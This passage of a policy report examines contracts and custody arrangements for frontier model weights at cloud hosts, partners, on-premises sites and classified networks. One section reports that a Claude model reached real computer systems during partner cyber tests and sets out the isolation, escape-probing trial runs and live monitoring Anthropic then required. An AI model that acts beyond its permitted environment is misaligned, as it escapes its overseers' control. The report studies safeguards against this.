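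The definition probably covers weights, but some of the terms attached to it are clearly meant for personal data. For example, the OpenAI contract's list of direct damages includes the costs of notifying the people affected and providing up to a year of credit monitoring, neither of which would help much after a theft of weights.

The OpenAI contract suits weights better in one respect. CoreWeave may not try to derive the "source code or underlying algorithms" of anything in OpenAI's environment, or give copies to third parties unless both companies agree. This would bar a host from studying a model it is only supposed to store. The contract makes exceptions for joint development work, and CoreWeave redacted part of them.

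### Ten clauses a weight-holding contract needs

In the table, "attested" means that the visible text of at least one of the two CoreWeave contracts contains the clause. "Partly attested" means that a related term is public but an important part of it is redacted, missing or too general. "Unknown" means that neither contract's visible text contains such a clause.

| Clause | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
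| Scope | Makes clear that the duties cover weights, including backups and modified versions | Partly attested |
| Named standard | Gives both sides a fixed list against which to judge the holder's security | Partly attested |
| Permitted locations | Limits the buildings and countries where copies may be | Unknown |
| Staff vetting | Keeps hostile or easily pressured people away from the machines | Unknown |
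| Key control | Decides who can decrypt the weights | Partly attested |
| Subcontractors | Extends the duties to landlords, repair companies and other suppliers | Attested |
| Incident notice | Gives the developer a chance to contain a theft | Partly attested |
| Audit | Lets the developer check whether the holder keeps its promises | Partly attested |
| Return or deletion | Removes the holder's copies when it no longer needs them | Attested |
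| Remedies | Compensates the developer and makes carelessness expensive | Partly attested |

**Named standard.** CoreWeave must protect OpenAI's data at least as rigorously as its own. It must also match the industry standards for similar cloud services, and the contract gives SOC 2 and ISO as examples. Unlike RAND's security levels, these standards don't specify which attackers the defenses should stop.

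If OpenAI wants stricter security, this counts under the contract as a request for a new feature. CoreWeave must provide it unless that would be technologically or commercially impracticable, and OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin. If CoreWeave refuses and OpenAI disagrees, they must meet within ten days to look for an alternative. This could be awkward for a developer whose safety framework requires stronger protection as soon as a model reaches a dangerous capability, because the two companies might not have agreed on a price by then.

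The contracts also limit how far CoreWeave can weaken its security. It may replace OpenAI's equipment with something similar only if this doesn't harm security. It promised Meta that it would not "materially decrease the security of the Service". If CoreWeave breaks that promise, Meta's only remedies are to end the contract and recover prepaid fees.

**Locations and staff.** CoreWeave's general terms don't restrict where the company may keep data, and they don't require background checks. The order forms probably name the data centers, since customers reserve specific equipment. CoreWeave's technicians need physical access to the servers to repair them. However, the OpenAI contract excludes the staff of CoreWeave and its subcontractors from its definition of users, and it bars CoreWeave from accessing the data except to comply with the law. A repair technician is therefore authorized to handle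 the servers but not to read the data on them. The dispute over who counts as an insider under Anthropic's policy centered on people in that position.

**Key control.** The Meta contract requires encryption in storage and in transit, but its visible terms don't specify who holds the keys. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, a customer can use its own key to encrypt a model it has customized in Bedrock, but Bedrock then gets permission to decrypt the model with that key. AWS may protect the original weights supplied by Anthropic and other developers differently.

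**Subcontractors.** The Meta contract has a flow-down clause, which requires CoreWeave to ensure that each subcontractor "expressly agrees to all applicable CoreWeave obligations". CoreWeave also needs Meta's written approval for every subcontractor. Under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave needs OpenAI's approval only for subcontracted work materially related to the service, and it can use its own affiliates without asking. CoreWeave promises OpenAI that its subcontractors will comply with the Security Standards and accepts liability for their actions as if they were its own.

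Meta's clause makes it more likely that the subcontractor knows its duties, while OpenAI's makes clear whom the developer can bring a claim against. A developer could ask for both. Neither contract appears to let the developer sue the subcontractor, so the privity problem remains.

**Incident notice.** OpenAI must tell CoreWeave about a security incident within 72 hours, but the deadline for CoreWeave to tell OpenAI is redacted. The definition of an incident is broad enough to include unauthorized entry to a subcontractor's facility associated with OpenAI's confidential information, even if there is no sign that anyone took data. If the landlord counts as a subcontractor, this covers a break-in at a leased building. After an incident, CoreWeave must preserve the evidence, help investigate and plan how to prevent a repeat.

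The Meta contract also bars CoreWeave from telling regulators, the media or anyone else about an incident without Meta's written approval, unless the law requires it. Companies have ordinary reasons for wanting a term like this, such as avoiding confusion while they investigate. But if a contract covering dangerous weights had the same term, the public might not learn about a theft unless the developer chose to disclose it or the law required disclosure.

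**Audit.** OpenAI can test CoreWeave's systems by trying to break into them, which many cloud customers can't do. OpenAI has to give CoreWeave the results and keep them confidential. It can also ask for information about the Security Standards, though the general terms don't provide for an inspection by an outside auditor. Meta can cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if CoreWeave won't cooperate with reasonable questions about its security.

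**Return or deletion.** CoreWeave must follow a "zero retention policy" for OpenAI's data, with the details in the missing exhibit. If CoreWeave terminates the contract, it must remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information before selling the servers or giving them to another customer. When Meta's contract ends, Meta can request deletion of all its data, including existing copies. CoreWeave then deletes the data after a recovery period, whose length is redacted. A recovery period lets customers undo accidental deletions, but it also gives someone more time to steal weights.

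Security duties may also lapse when a contract ends. The OpenAI contract's list of surviving terms includes confidentiality and deletion but omits the clause that requires CoreWeave to maintain its security safeguards. A court might find that this clause survives anyway, because the contract also preserves any term that should survive "by its nature". An explicit term that keeps the safeguards in force until the last copy is gone would be safer.

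### What have serving partners and licensees accepted?

A serving partner runs the model itself, so it takes on most of the security work that OpenAI does on CoreWeave's servers. The best public evidence is AWS's documentation for Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* confirms that developers can't enter the accounts that contain their models. AWS re:Post's *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible* quotes an older description that called them "escrow" accounts, to which developers uploaded their models. AWS owns and operates the accounts, whereas escrow usually involves a neutral custodian.

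It is less clear which of AWS's own employees can reach the weights. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a security model of "zero operator access" while explaining how AWS handles customers' inputs and outputs. The same design might also protect the weights, but the description doesn't establish that.

Developers can impose conditions on Amazon, at least to prevent misuse. AWS discloses that some developers require human review of how customers use their models as a "condition of access". AWS employees do the review, and the developer doesn't see the content. Developers that can require this can presumably also negotiate how Amazon stores their weights. Anthropic's list of nine security controls for partners suggests that Anthropic has done so, although the contract wording isn't public.

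Even less is public about contracts with licensees. OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last through 2032, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to the weights. The announcement doesn't cover how Microsoft must protect its copies, or whether it must delete them when the license ends.

### Anthropic's rules for partners that test its models

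In August 2026, Anthropic published much more detailed requirements for companies that run cybersecurity tests on its models. These companies use the models but may not hold the weights. Even so, the requirements are a rare public example of what a developer demands of outside organizations.

Anthropic wrote the rules after its models got into real computer systems during tests. In three incidents that it reported on July 30, a partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of that environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and asked every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to four sets of practices:

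- **Isolation.** Tests should run in a sealed environment that connects only to the model's interface, with the access keys stored elsewhere. The partner should verify the configuration before every test.
- **Trial runs.** The partner should first have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision. It should also check that the task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task may look for a solution outside the permitted area.
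- **Clear limits.** Every prompt should specify which targets and actions are allowed. It should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, end any test that goes out of bounds and alert a person.

The distinction between instructions and descriptions comes from the incidents. In its setup, the partner had told Claude that it had no internet access, which may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.

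Anthropic has since resumed outside tests with these practices in place, so they appear to be a condition of access, even though Anthropic only "asked" partners to commit to them. Anthropic doesn't describe an audit or a penalty. It may not need much of either, because it can cut off a partner that uses a model through its interface. A contract with a partner that holds the weights would need stronger terms on inspection and deletion, because the developer couldn't cut off access in the same way.

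A developer could still require a partner to follow some of the practices, such as verifying that a server is properly isolated before loading weights onto it, or having testers look for ways to copy the weights out. Anthropic is preparing rules for partners that use Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

### When the host is also an investor or a rival

The two CoreWeave contracts suggest that a developer's bargaining power affects which clauses a holder will accept. Under the 2023 contract, CoreWeave could choose whether to provide a feature that Meta requested, and could suspend Meta's service at its own discretion to protect its network. Under the 2025 contract, it had to provide the features OpenAI requested unless they were impracticable, and could suspend the service only in a few specified situations. OpenAI was a very large customer and was due to receive $350 million of CoreWeave's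 stock, according to CoreWeave (2025). But the contracts are more than a year apart and cover different services, so bargaining power may not explain all of the difference.

Anthropic's position is more complicated because some of its hosts are also investors, competitors or both. Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spending over $100 billion on AWS, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Two months earlier, Amazon had invested $50 billion in OpenAI.

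A host that has invested in the developer has a reason to prevent leaks. A public leak of Claude's weights, for example, would reduce the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic. The investment is a weaker safeguard against the host secretly using the weights itself, because the host might gain more from improving its own models than it lost on its shares. Partners probably don't have much influence over Anthropic's security demands through shareholder votes, since many of their shares may carry none. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a class of nonvoting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners".

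Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceXAI, the rival developer also known as xAI. It has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion under deals that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Once all the capacity is available, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Its minimum commitment to Amazon is $110 billion over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year. The SpaceXAI deals make a competitor one of Anthropic's most important suppliers, but we can't tell from the spending how many copies of Claude are on SpaceXAI's machines.

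Anthropic warned investors that the big cloud companies could favor their own AI products over Claude in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic didn't present such favoritism as a response to security demands, but a developer that fears losing capacity may hesitate to insist on an expensive control or an unwelcome inspection.

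Anthropic would also find it hard to leave its hosts. It has $475 billion of computing commitments over the next decade, most of them noncancelable, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported that it uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude, and moving that work to another company's chips would take time. The hosts may also be important customers. The New Republic reports that two business clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

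"Noncancelable" usually means that a customer can't leave just because it has changed its mind. It may still be able to leave if the host commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, as OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave allows. Under that contract, a material violation of any of several documents, including the maintenance policy, automatically counts as a material breach. The Security Standards aren't on that list, so OpenAI might have to argue that a security failure was serious enough to justify termination. A developer with enough bargaining power could avoid that argument by having the security exhibit added to the list.

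A host can also become a rival after the contract is signed. Meta can end its agreement with CoreWeave if a direct competitor buys the company. The OpenAI contract lets either company transfer the agreement in a merger or sale without the other's consent, though the next sentence, which is redacted, might limit this right. A developer's right to end the contract should include the right to have every copy of its weights deleted before the new owner takes control.

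### What could a developer recover after a theft?

Suppose a host fails to install a security update that its contract requires, and this lets a criminal group break into the host's storage system, copy the weights and sell them. The compensation the developer can recover may depend on which clause the host has broken.

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave sets a separate limit on damages for a breach of the Security Standards, but the amount is redacted. CoreWeave also wouldn't have to pay for revenue OpenAI lost because of such a breach. But if a theft of weights counts as a breach of confidentiality, there is no limit and OpenAI can claim lost revenue. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it does, because CoreWeave promised to protect confidential information from access by third parties. CoreWeave could reply that the separate limit would mean little if every theft of data were also a breach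 of confidentiality.

CoreWeave's contract with Meta rules out that argument by specifying that a breach of the security section is not a breach of confidentiality. The redacted limit therefore applies, and Meta can't claim lost profits. Whether a contract includes this sentence could change the host's liability for the same theft by billions of dollars.

The OpenAI contract doesn't limit damages for willful misconduct or gross negligence, which should cover a theft by the host itself, such as an executive ordering employees to copy the weights. New York law governs both contracts, and New York courts generally won't enforce a limit on damages for a company's intentional wrongdoing. The developer would still have to discover the theft and prove who was responsible.

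Even unlimited liability might not cover the damage, because the host might go bankrupt before paying. A limit on damages is often a fraction of what the customer pays. OpenAI's deals with CoreWeave total about $22.4 billion, and a successful attack with a stolen model could cost far more. Anthropic told investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The company also warned that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient." Anthropic was writing about AI risks in general, but a theft of weights could lead to that kind of incident.

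Most victims of such an attack would have no contract with either company. If they sued OpenAI, OpenAI could ask CoreWeave to cover the claims to the extent that CoreWeave's security breach had caused them, again up to the redacted limit. If they couldn't sue successfully, neither company would pay for the harm, and CoreWeave would have less reason to spend money on preventing it.

A deletion certificate is a signed statement that the holder has destroyed its copies. Neither CoreWeave contract visibly requires one, though a developer could easily add it. The certificate gives a named person a reason to check the backups, and a false one would make the holder easier to sue. But it can't prove that no copy remains, because the holder may have forgotten a backup or an employee may have made a copy without the company's knowledge. A registry of copies, like the one in the EU Code, would make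 the certificate more credible.

A court order, or injunction, can be more useful than money if the developer acts quickly. It can require a former licensee to stop using a model, or stop a competitor from running a copy obtained from a dishonest employee. It works only against people whom the developer can identify and the court can reach. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's warnings to investors include theft by foreign governments, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to obey a US judge.

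### Why trade secret law rewards careful contracts

A developer seeking an injunction in the United States would probably rely on trade secret law, since it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, but only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". A developer that gives its weights to a partner with no duty to protect them may lose that protection. The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that disclosing a trade secret to people with no duty of confidentiality ends the owner's property right.

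The law therefore gives developers a reason to write confidentiality, access and deletion clauses even when they don't expect to recover much money from the holder, because the clauses help them pursue others who obtain the weights. If a licensee's employee sells the weights to a competitor, the developer has no contract with the competitor, but it can sue under the act if the competitor knew or had reason to know that the weights were stolen. A court can order the competitor to stop using the weights, award damages for the developer's losses and the competitor's gains, and add up to twice that amount if the theft was willful and malicious. In extraordinary cases, it can have the copies seized before the competitor knows about the lawsuit.

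"Reasonable measures" is a much lower standard than the higher levels on RAND's scale. Courts consider the circumstances, including the value of the secret and the cost of protecting it, and they don't require an owner to stop every thief. A developer could meet the legal test with confidentiality agreements, restricted access and ordinary security, and still be unable to stop a state-backed attacker. But a clause that nobody enforces may not be enough. If a developer knew a partner was ignoring the access rules and did nothing, a defendant could argue that the developer hadn't taken reasonable measures.

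Trade secret law is also of little use once the weights are public. In 2004, a California appeals court overturned an order barring a man from posting a program for decrypting DVDs, partly because the code had spread so widely online that it was probably no longer secret. The developer of a leaked model could still sue the original thief for damages, but it would struggle to stop everyone else who had downloaded a copy. Its best chance is to get an injunction before the weights spread, so the host's deadline for reporting a break-in is one of the most important terms in the contract.

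## What terms apply when closed models run on customer premises, sovereign clouds or classified networks?

Some organizations can't or don't want to send their data to a developer's servers. A bank may have to keep customer records in its own buildings, and a weapons laboratory can't put nuclear data on the internet. Some governments use a sovereign cloud, which keeps the data and the people running the machines under one country's control. To sell to these customers, a developer has to put a copy of the weights at a site that the customer controls or has chosen.

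At these sites, the security duties often fall on the model's supplier rather than the host. A commercial host like CoreWeave promises to protect its customer's files, but a government that brings in a model requires the supplier to prove it is fit to handle government secrets. Most of the published rules exist to protect those secrets, though the same guards and locks may incidentally protect the weights.

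### What a developer loses at a customer's site

When a model runs on its usual hosts, the developer can watch how people use it, install a fix within hours, shut it down and have some say in who works on the machines. How much of this control the developer keeps at a customer's site depends largely on whether the site stays connected to the developer.

Google sells both kinds of site under the name Google Distributed Cloud (GDC). *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes GDC connected, where Google manages the software on the customer's own hardware, and GDC air-gapped, which runs on hardware from Google and is physically separate from the internet and other outside networks. The table compares what the two designs generally allow, though a contract may give the developer less.

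| What the developer wants to do | Connected site | Air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse or theft | From a distance, if the customer agrees to share the data | Only through people or software on the site |
| Fix a flaw | By remote update | By carrying in an update or replacing the machine |
| Shut the model down | Remotely, or automatically when the connection fails | Only through someone on the site, or an expiry date built into the software |
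| Choose the staff | Depends on who operates the machines | Depends on who operates the machines |

An air gap prevents live remote monitoring, remote updates and remote shutdown. If the customer allows it, the developer can still send its own employees to run and monitor the system on site, though their reports will take longer to reach headquarters.

An expiry date could partly replace remote shutdown. The software would stop working after, say, 90 days unless someone brought in a new key. Customers who buy an air-gapped system because they fear losing service in a crisis would probably object, and the military would have an especially strong reason to.

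Losing remote shutdown makes little difference to theft, because a developer can't shut down a stolen copy. Shutdown mainly helps against an authorized customer who breaks the contract or keeps using the model after the license ends. Slow updates are a more direct security problem, because a known flaw in the serving software stays unpatched until someone brings the fix to the site. But the air gap blocks the easiest way to steal the weights, which is to send them out over the internet. A thief would need an accomplice on the site or some other way to carry terabytes of data out of the building.

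### Gemini in a customer's own building

Google gives up less control with its connected product. According to Google Cloud, the customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips in an exact configuration Google has certified, and gives Google the machine's identification details. A Google technician then visits to install the software. Under Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer is responsible for maintaining the hardware, and Google continues to manage the software.

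The server has to keep sending Google an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware, to prove that it is running the approved software. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the protected virtual machines that contain the model shut down until the connection returns. Google could therefore presumably shut down a customer's model remotely by refusing to accept the attestation. This arrangement also creates a new weakness for the customer, because a long internet outage stops the model.

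These are technical conditions for running the product. They don't cover who may enter the server room, how soon the customer must report a break-in, or what happens to the server when the customer stops using it. Any such terms would have to come from the contract.

Google's choice of which model to send also limits what a thief could get. Google's documentation for the connected product lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from its smaller and faster line. Sambi announced newer Flash models for connected customers in April 2026, but only as a preview. A stolen Flash model would still be a loss, but it would give the thief much less than Google's most capable weights would.

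Customers can "host, control, and manage" the air-gapped product on their own premises, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Google or a "trusted partner" can instead manage the system and support its users, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions*. The choice of operator affects who monitors the weights. Google's white paper on the product's security describes continuous monitoring and audit logs for sites that Google operates. At other sites, monitoring presumably depends on the partner or the customer.

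Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version, DataCentreNews UK reports. Google presents this as an advantage for customers who worry about depending on a foreign provider for critical services, but a developer concerned about the security of its weights would see it as a disadvantage.

Cirrascale, a San Diego cloud company, is another possible holder of model weights. It offers Gemini on a single server in its own data centers or at the customer's site, and says the system can run connected or fully air-gapped. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that either Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware. He called the model "full blown Gemini", but that could mean a complete copy of a Flash model.

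Driggers also described two ways to update the model. The server can briefly connect to Google over a private line to load a new version. If the customer can never allow a connection, Cirrascale purges the old server, takes it away and delivers a new one. Replacing the server lets an air-gapped customer keep up with new versions, but a machine that held weights then leaves the building at every update. Security therefore depends on the purge and on the sealed hardware, which Driggers says loses the model when the power goes off and locks itself after tampering.

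### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

In 2025 OpenAI sent one of its reasoning models to Los Alamos. *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install the model on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Researchers from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

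That May, an OpenAI representative and armed guards brought the weights of the o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to a passage from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. OpenAI had released o3 only the month before, and it was one of the most capable models of the time.

The o3 weights probably weren't on a classified network at first. According to Vox, scientists initially used Venado for a wide range of research, and it moved to a secure network in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on August 28 that o3 was running on the classified network, but dated the move only to "earlier this year". If Vox's dates are right, the weights spent about three months on a machine with a less restricted network. The later move doesn't show whether Los Alamos guarded the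 machine well during that time.

The weights are now on a government-owned machine at a laboratory that a contractor, Triad National Security, manages for the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency. Triad's employees presumably run the machine. In its announcement, the laboratory doesn't explain who can copy the weights, whether OpenAI's staff can inspect the system or whether the laboratory must eventually delete its copy.

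Open models have probably overtaken o3 since 2025, so a thief would now gain less by stealing the copy at Los Alamos. But the lab planned another AI deployment for 2026, and each new closed model installed there would create the same theft risk with more valuable weights.

### Claude and OpenAI's models in classified clouds

Most US agencies that use closed models for classified work don't need their own supercomputer, because Amazon and Microsoft run separate clouds for classified data, with isolated networks and cleared staff. As with ordinary cloud hosting, a cloud company controls the machines, but the model's developer can't simply log in from its office.

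The government version of Claude was on AWS's classified clouds in February 2026, and many military users reached it through Maven, a data analysis platform from Palantir, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Palantir could offer access without holding the weights, and Anthropic's inventory suggests that AWS held them.

In May 2024 Microsoft, which licenses OpenAI's models, disclosed that it had put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. This was almost two years before OpenAI made its own agreement to deploy models on the Defense Department's classified networks. A developer that licenses its weights can therefore lose some control over which governments' computers run them, unless the license requires the developer's consent.

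OpenAI has published more of its terms than most defense suppliers do. It released *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on February 28, a day after the deal, and added to it on March 2. The document is mainly meant to reassure readers about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but three of the terms affect who controls the weights.

**Cloud-only deployment.** OpenAI won't put its models on edge devices, which are computers near the point of use, such as those in a military drone or vehicle. It chose this limit to prevent the use of its models in autonomous weapons. The limit also keeps the weights in a few large data centers and off equipment that an enemy could capture, but it doesn't specify which cloud must host them. When OpenAI's deal with the Defense Department was announced, its models weren't yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI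 strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Putting them there would give another host a copy of the weights.

OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack" and expects to run and update the classifiers in it, which are programs that flag forbidden uses. A developer can therefore keep monitoring its model on a classified network, as long as it can get people or software inside. But classifiers examine what users type and what the model answers, so they wouldn't flag an administrator who copies the weights from a disk.

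**Cleared staff.** OpenAI's engineers will work with the department, and its safety researchers will be "in the loop". Both groups need security clearances. They would be the people at OpenAI most likely to notice a missing control or an unexplained copy of the weights. But the government decides who gets a clearance and can withdraw it. Cleared employees also may not be allowed to tell uncleared managers what they have seen. If the executive who signs off on OpenAI's security has no clearance, they may have to rely on a colleague's assurance.

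OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. The contract language it published covers permitted uses but not storing, copying or deleting the weights. The rest of the contract may cover these. If it doesn't, OpenAI could end the contract and still have to trust the department or its cloud host to delete every copy.

Los Alamos already had o3 on its own machine, so OpenAI did not apply the cloud-only limit to every government customer. The two cases may differ because a weapons laboratory running scientific calculations raises different concerns from an army deploying a model in the field. A company's published terms for one agency are therefore weak evidence of its terms for another.

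### What is public about the other defense deals

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026). In a July letter to the Pentagon, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed these seven companies and Oracle, and complained that the Pentagon had released "virtually no details" of the contracts (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren, 2026).

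Not all of these deals involve closed weights. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's agreement centers on its open Nemotron models and that Reflection AI is also working on open models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computing environments, so they are likely to hold other companies' weights as well as any of their own. OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer, but that doesn't mean Google or SpaceX asked for a cloud-only limit or for cleared staff of their own.

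Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, through a lawsuit over the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The original contracts date from July 2025 and were worth up to $200 million each. The first release included one contract on classified deployment, OpenAI's.

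Even a released contract may not show what the parties agreed. One of the documents asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the document a draft and said it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released pages was marked as a draft. Security clauses in these files may likewise not be binding.

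Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. As of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

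Moving the work to other models doesn't delete Claude's weights. Anthropic could ask for a deletion certificate, but someone with a clearance would have to check the machines, and the department might no longer want Anthropic's people there. AWS may be able to help because it runs the classified clouds and still hosts Anthropic elsewhere. A developer that deals directly with a government has no intermediary, so its contract should give named, cleared employees access to the machines until they have confirmed the deletion.

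### What the government checks

A supplier usually needs several approvals before it can handle sensitive government data. The approval schemes long predate frontier AI models and weren't written for model weights, so the last column of the table gives their likely effect on weights.

| Approval | What the government examines | Likely effect on weights |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorization | Whether a cloud service has the controls required for federal data of a given sensitivity | Better access control, logging and repair of known flaws |
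| Defense Department impact level | Whether a cloud service may hold defense data of a given sensitivity | At the classified levels, isolated networks and cleared staff |
| Facility clearance | A company's ownership, senior managers and ability to protect classified information | Less risk of foreign control over the company that holds them |
| Personnel clearance | An individual's background, loyalties and vulnerability to pressure | Fewer hostile or easily blackmailed people near the machines |

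Noury reports that the May agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is for data classified up to Secret. Level 7 apparently refers to Top Secret data, because Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* describes the same networks as secret and top-secret. Google Cloud also offers Gemini on its air-gapped product, which is authorized for Secret and Top Secret missions.

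Under facility clearance rules, a contractor that gives a subcontractor classified work must also give it written security instructions for that work, and the subcontractor needs its own clearance. These flow-down requirements are stricter than any visible in the CoreWeave contracts. But they apply only to classified information, and a commercial model's weights don't become classified just because an agency buys access to the model.

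The government sets the required security level based on how much harm it would suffer if it lost its data. If an agency uses a frontier model only to summarize public documents, a low level may be enough for its purposes, but the weights on the server are just as dangerous as they would be on a Top Secret network. A developer that relied on the government's rating would have the weakest protection for its weights where the customer's work was least sensitive.

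The rules at classified sites align more closely with the developer's interests. Guards who search for hidden drives will find one containing weights as readily as one containing war plans. If an agency trains a model further on classified data, the resulting weights will probably be classified too, which would make stealing them a national security crime. However, the developer may then be unable to retrieve the new version or let its uncleared staff examine it.

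Approval has also become faster. Newer AI suppliers told Reuters that the military took less than three months to bring them onto secret and top-secret networks, down from 18 months or more, according to Republic World's version of the story. Much of the old delay may have been paperwork and waiting, but reviewers may also check less now. Because the process has changed this much, a developer can't assume that accreditation always means the same level of security.

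### Is a classified site the best-guarded holder?

A copy of the weights in a Top Secret cloud may well be the hardest one for an outside attacker to steal. Classified networks are meant to resist the attackers that Anthropic excluded from ASL-3, such as states that specifically target the company. Los Alamos has guarded nuclear weapons secrets for decades, mainly against foreign intelligence services, and its physical security and staff vetting are probably far better than those of an ordinary data center.

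Insiders are a more serious problem. In 2016 a CIA software engineer, Joshua Schulte, stole the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network, and WikiLeaks began publishing stolen documents in March 2017. An internal CIA report estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, and the upper estimate is large enough to include a frontier model's weights. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published the documents, and its investigators acknowledged that they might otherwise never have known.

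The Schulte case shows that air-gapped networks with security-cleared users still need alerts on file access. Investigators found that users' activity on the network wasn't monitored and that people shared administrator passwords. Classified sites have had years to fix such weaknesses, but a developer with no right to inspect can't tell whether a particular site has. It would also have trouble learning about a theft, because the government could classify the incident.

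The developer may also want protection from the government itself. An agency could keep using a model after the contract ended, or alter the weights to remove safeguards that the developer insisted on. Locks and clearances can't prevent this because the government controls them. An injunction might work against a dishonest company, but it is much harder to get against an agency because the federal trade secret law exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies. The developer could probably claim compensation, but a judge would be unlikely to order the military to switch off a system it was using.

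A developer may therefore reasonably prefer a classified site to a commercial one if it mainly fears foreign spies, but perhaps not if it mainly fears losing control over the model. OpenAI's arrangement tries to address both concerns by combining the government's guards with OpenAI's own software and cleared staff. This is a better custody arrangement than handing over the weights and leaving, provided those staff have the right to inspect how the weights are stored as well as how soldiers use the model.

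### Companies and foreign governments

An ordinary company that runs a closed model on its premises has no armed guards or clearance system. Driggers expects demand from banks, drug developers and research institutions. A large bank may have excellent security, while a university may let many people near its servers. Nobody accredits these sites by default, so the developer must rely on the contract, the sealed hardware and, if the site is connected, its ability to shut the model down. The developer also has some advantages over a supplier to the military, since it can sue a bank in an ordinary court and refuse to send the next model.

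The French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere have made private deployment central to their business. When Mistral launched its closed Medium 3 model in May 2025, it offered to let customers run it on as few as four of their own AI chips. This low hardware requirement makes the model easy to sell to many sites, each of which then has a copy to protect. An employee of an early customer had already leaked one of Mistral's models. Cohere has published the weights of several of its models for noncommercial research, so the theft of one of those models from a customer would cost it some license fees but wouldn't make the weights public for the first time.

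Foreign governments are also a separate case, because a US clearance covers neither their staff nor their buildings. Three Singaporean government agencies were among the early users of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. A US developer may find it harder to learn how the local clearance system works or to get its own people cleared, though the sites may be as secure as American ones.

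Local control also changes whose laws apply. Customers want sovereign clouds partly to avoid foreign demands for their data, according to DataCentreNews UK. But a sovereign cloud also puts the weights within reach of the local government, which might order the operator to hand over a copy. Driggers sees a market in smaller countries where Google has no data centers. Google would have few staff there to notice such an order and perhaps little influence over the response. A contract can require the operator to warn the developer, but local law may forbid the warning.

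Stargate UAE divides control differently. OpenAI announced the project in May 2025 as a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Under the plan, G42, an Emirati company whose chairman was also the country's national security adviser, would build the cluster, and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would operate it.

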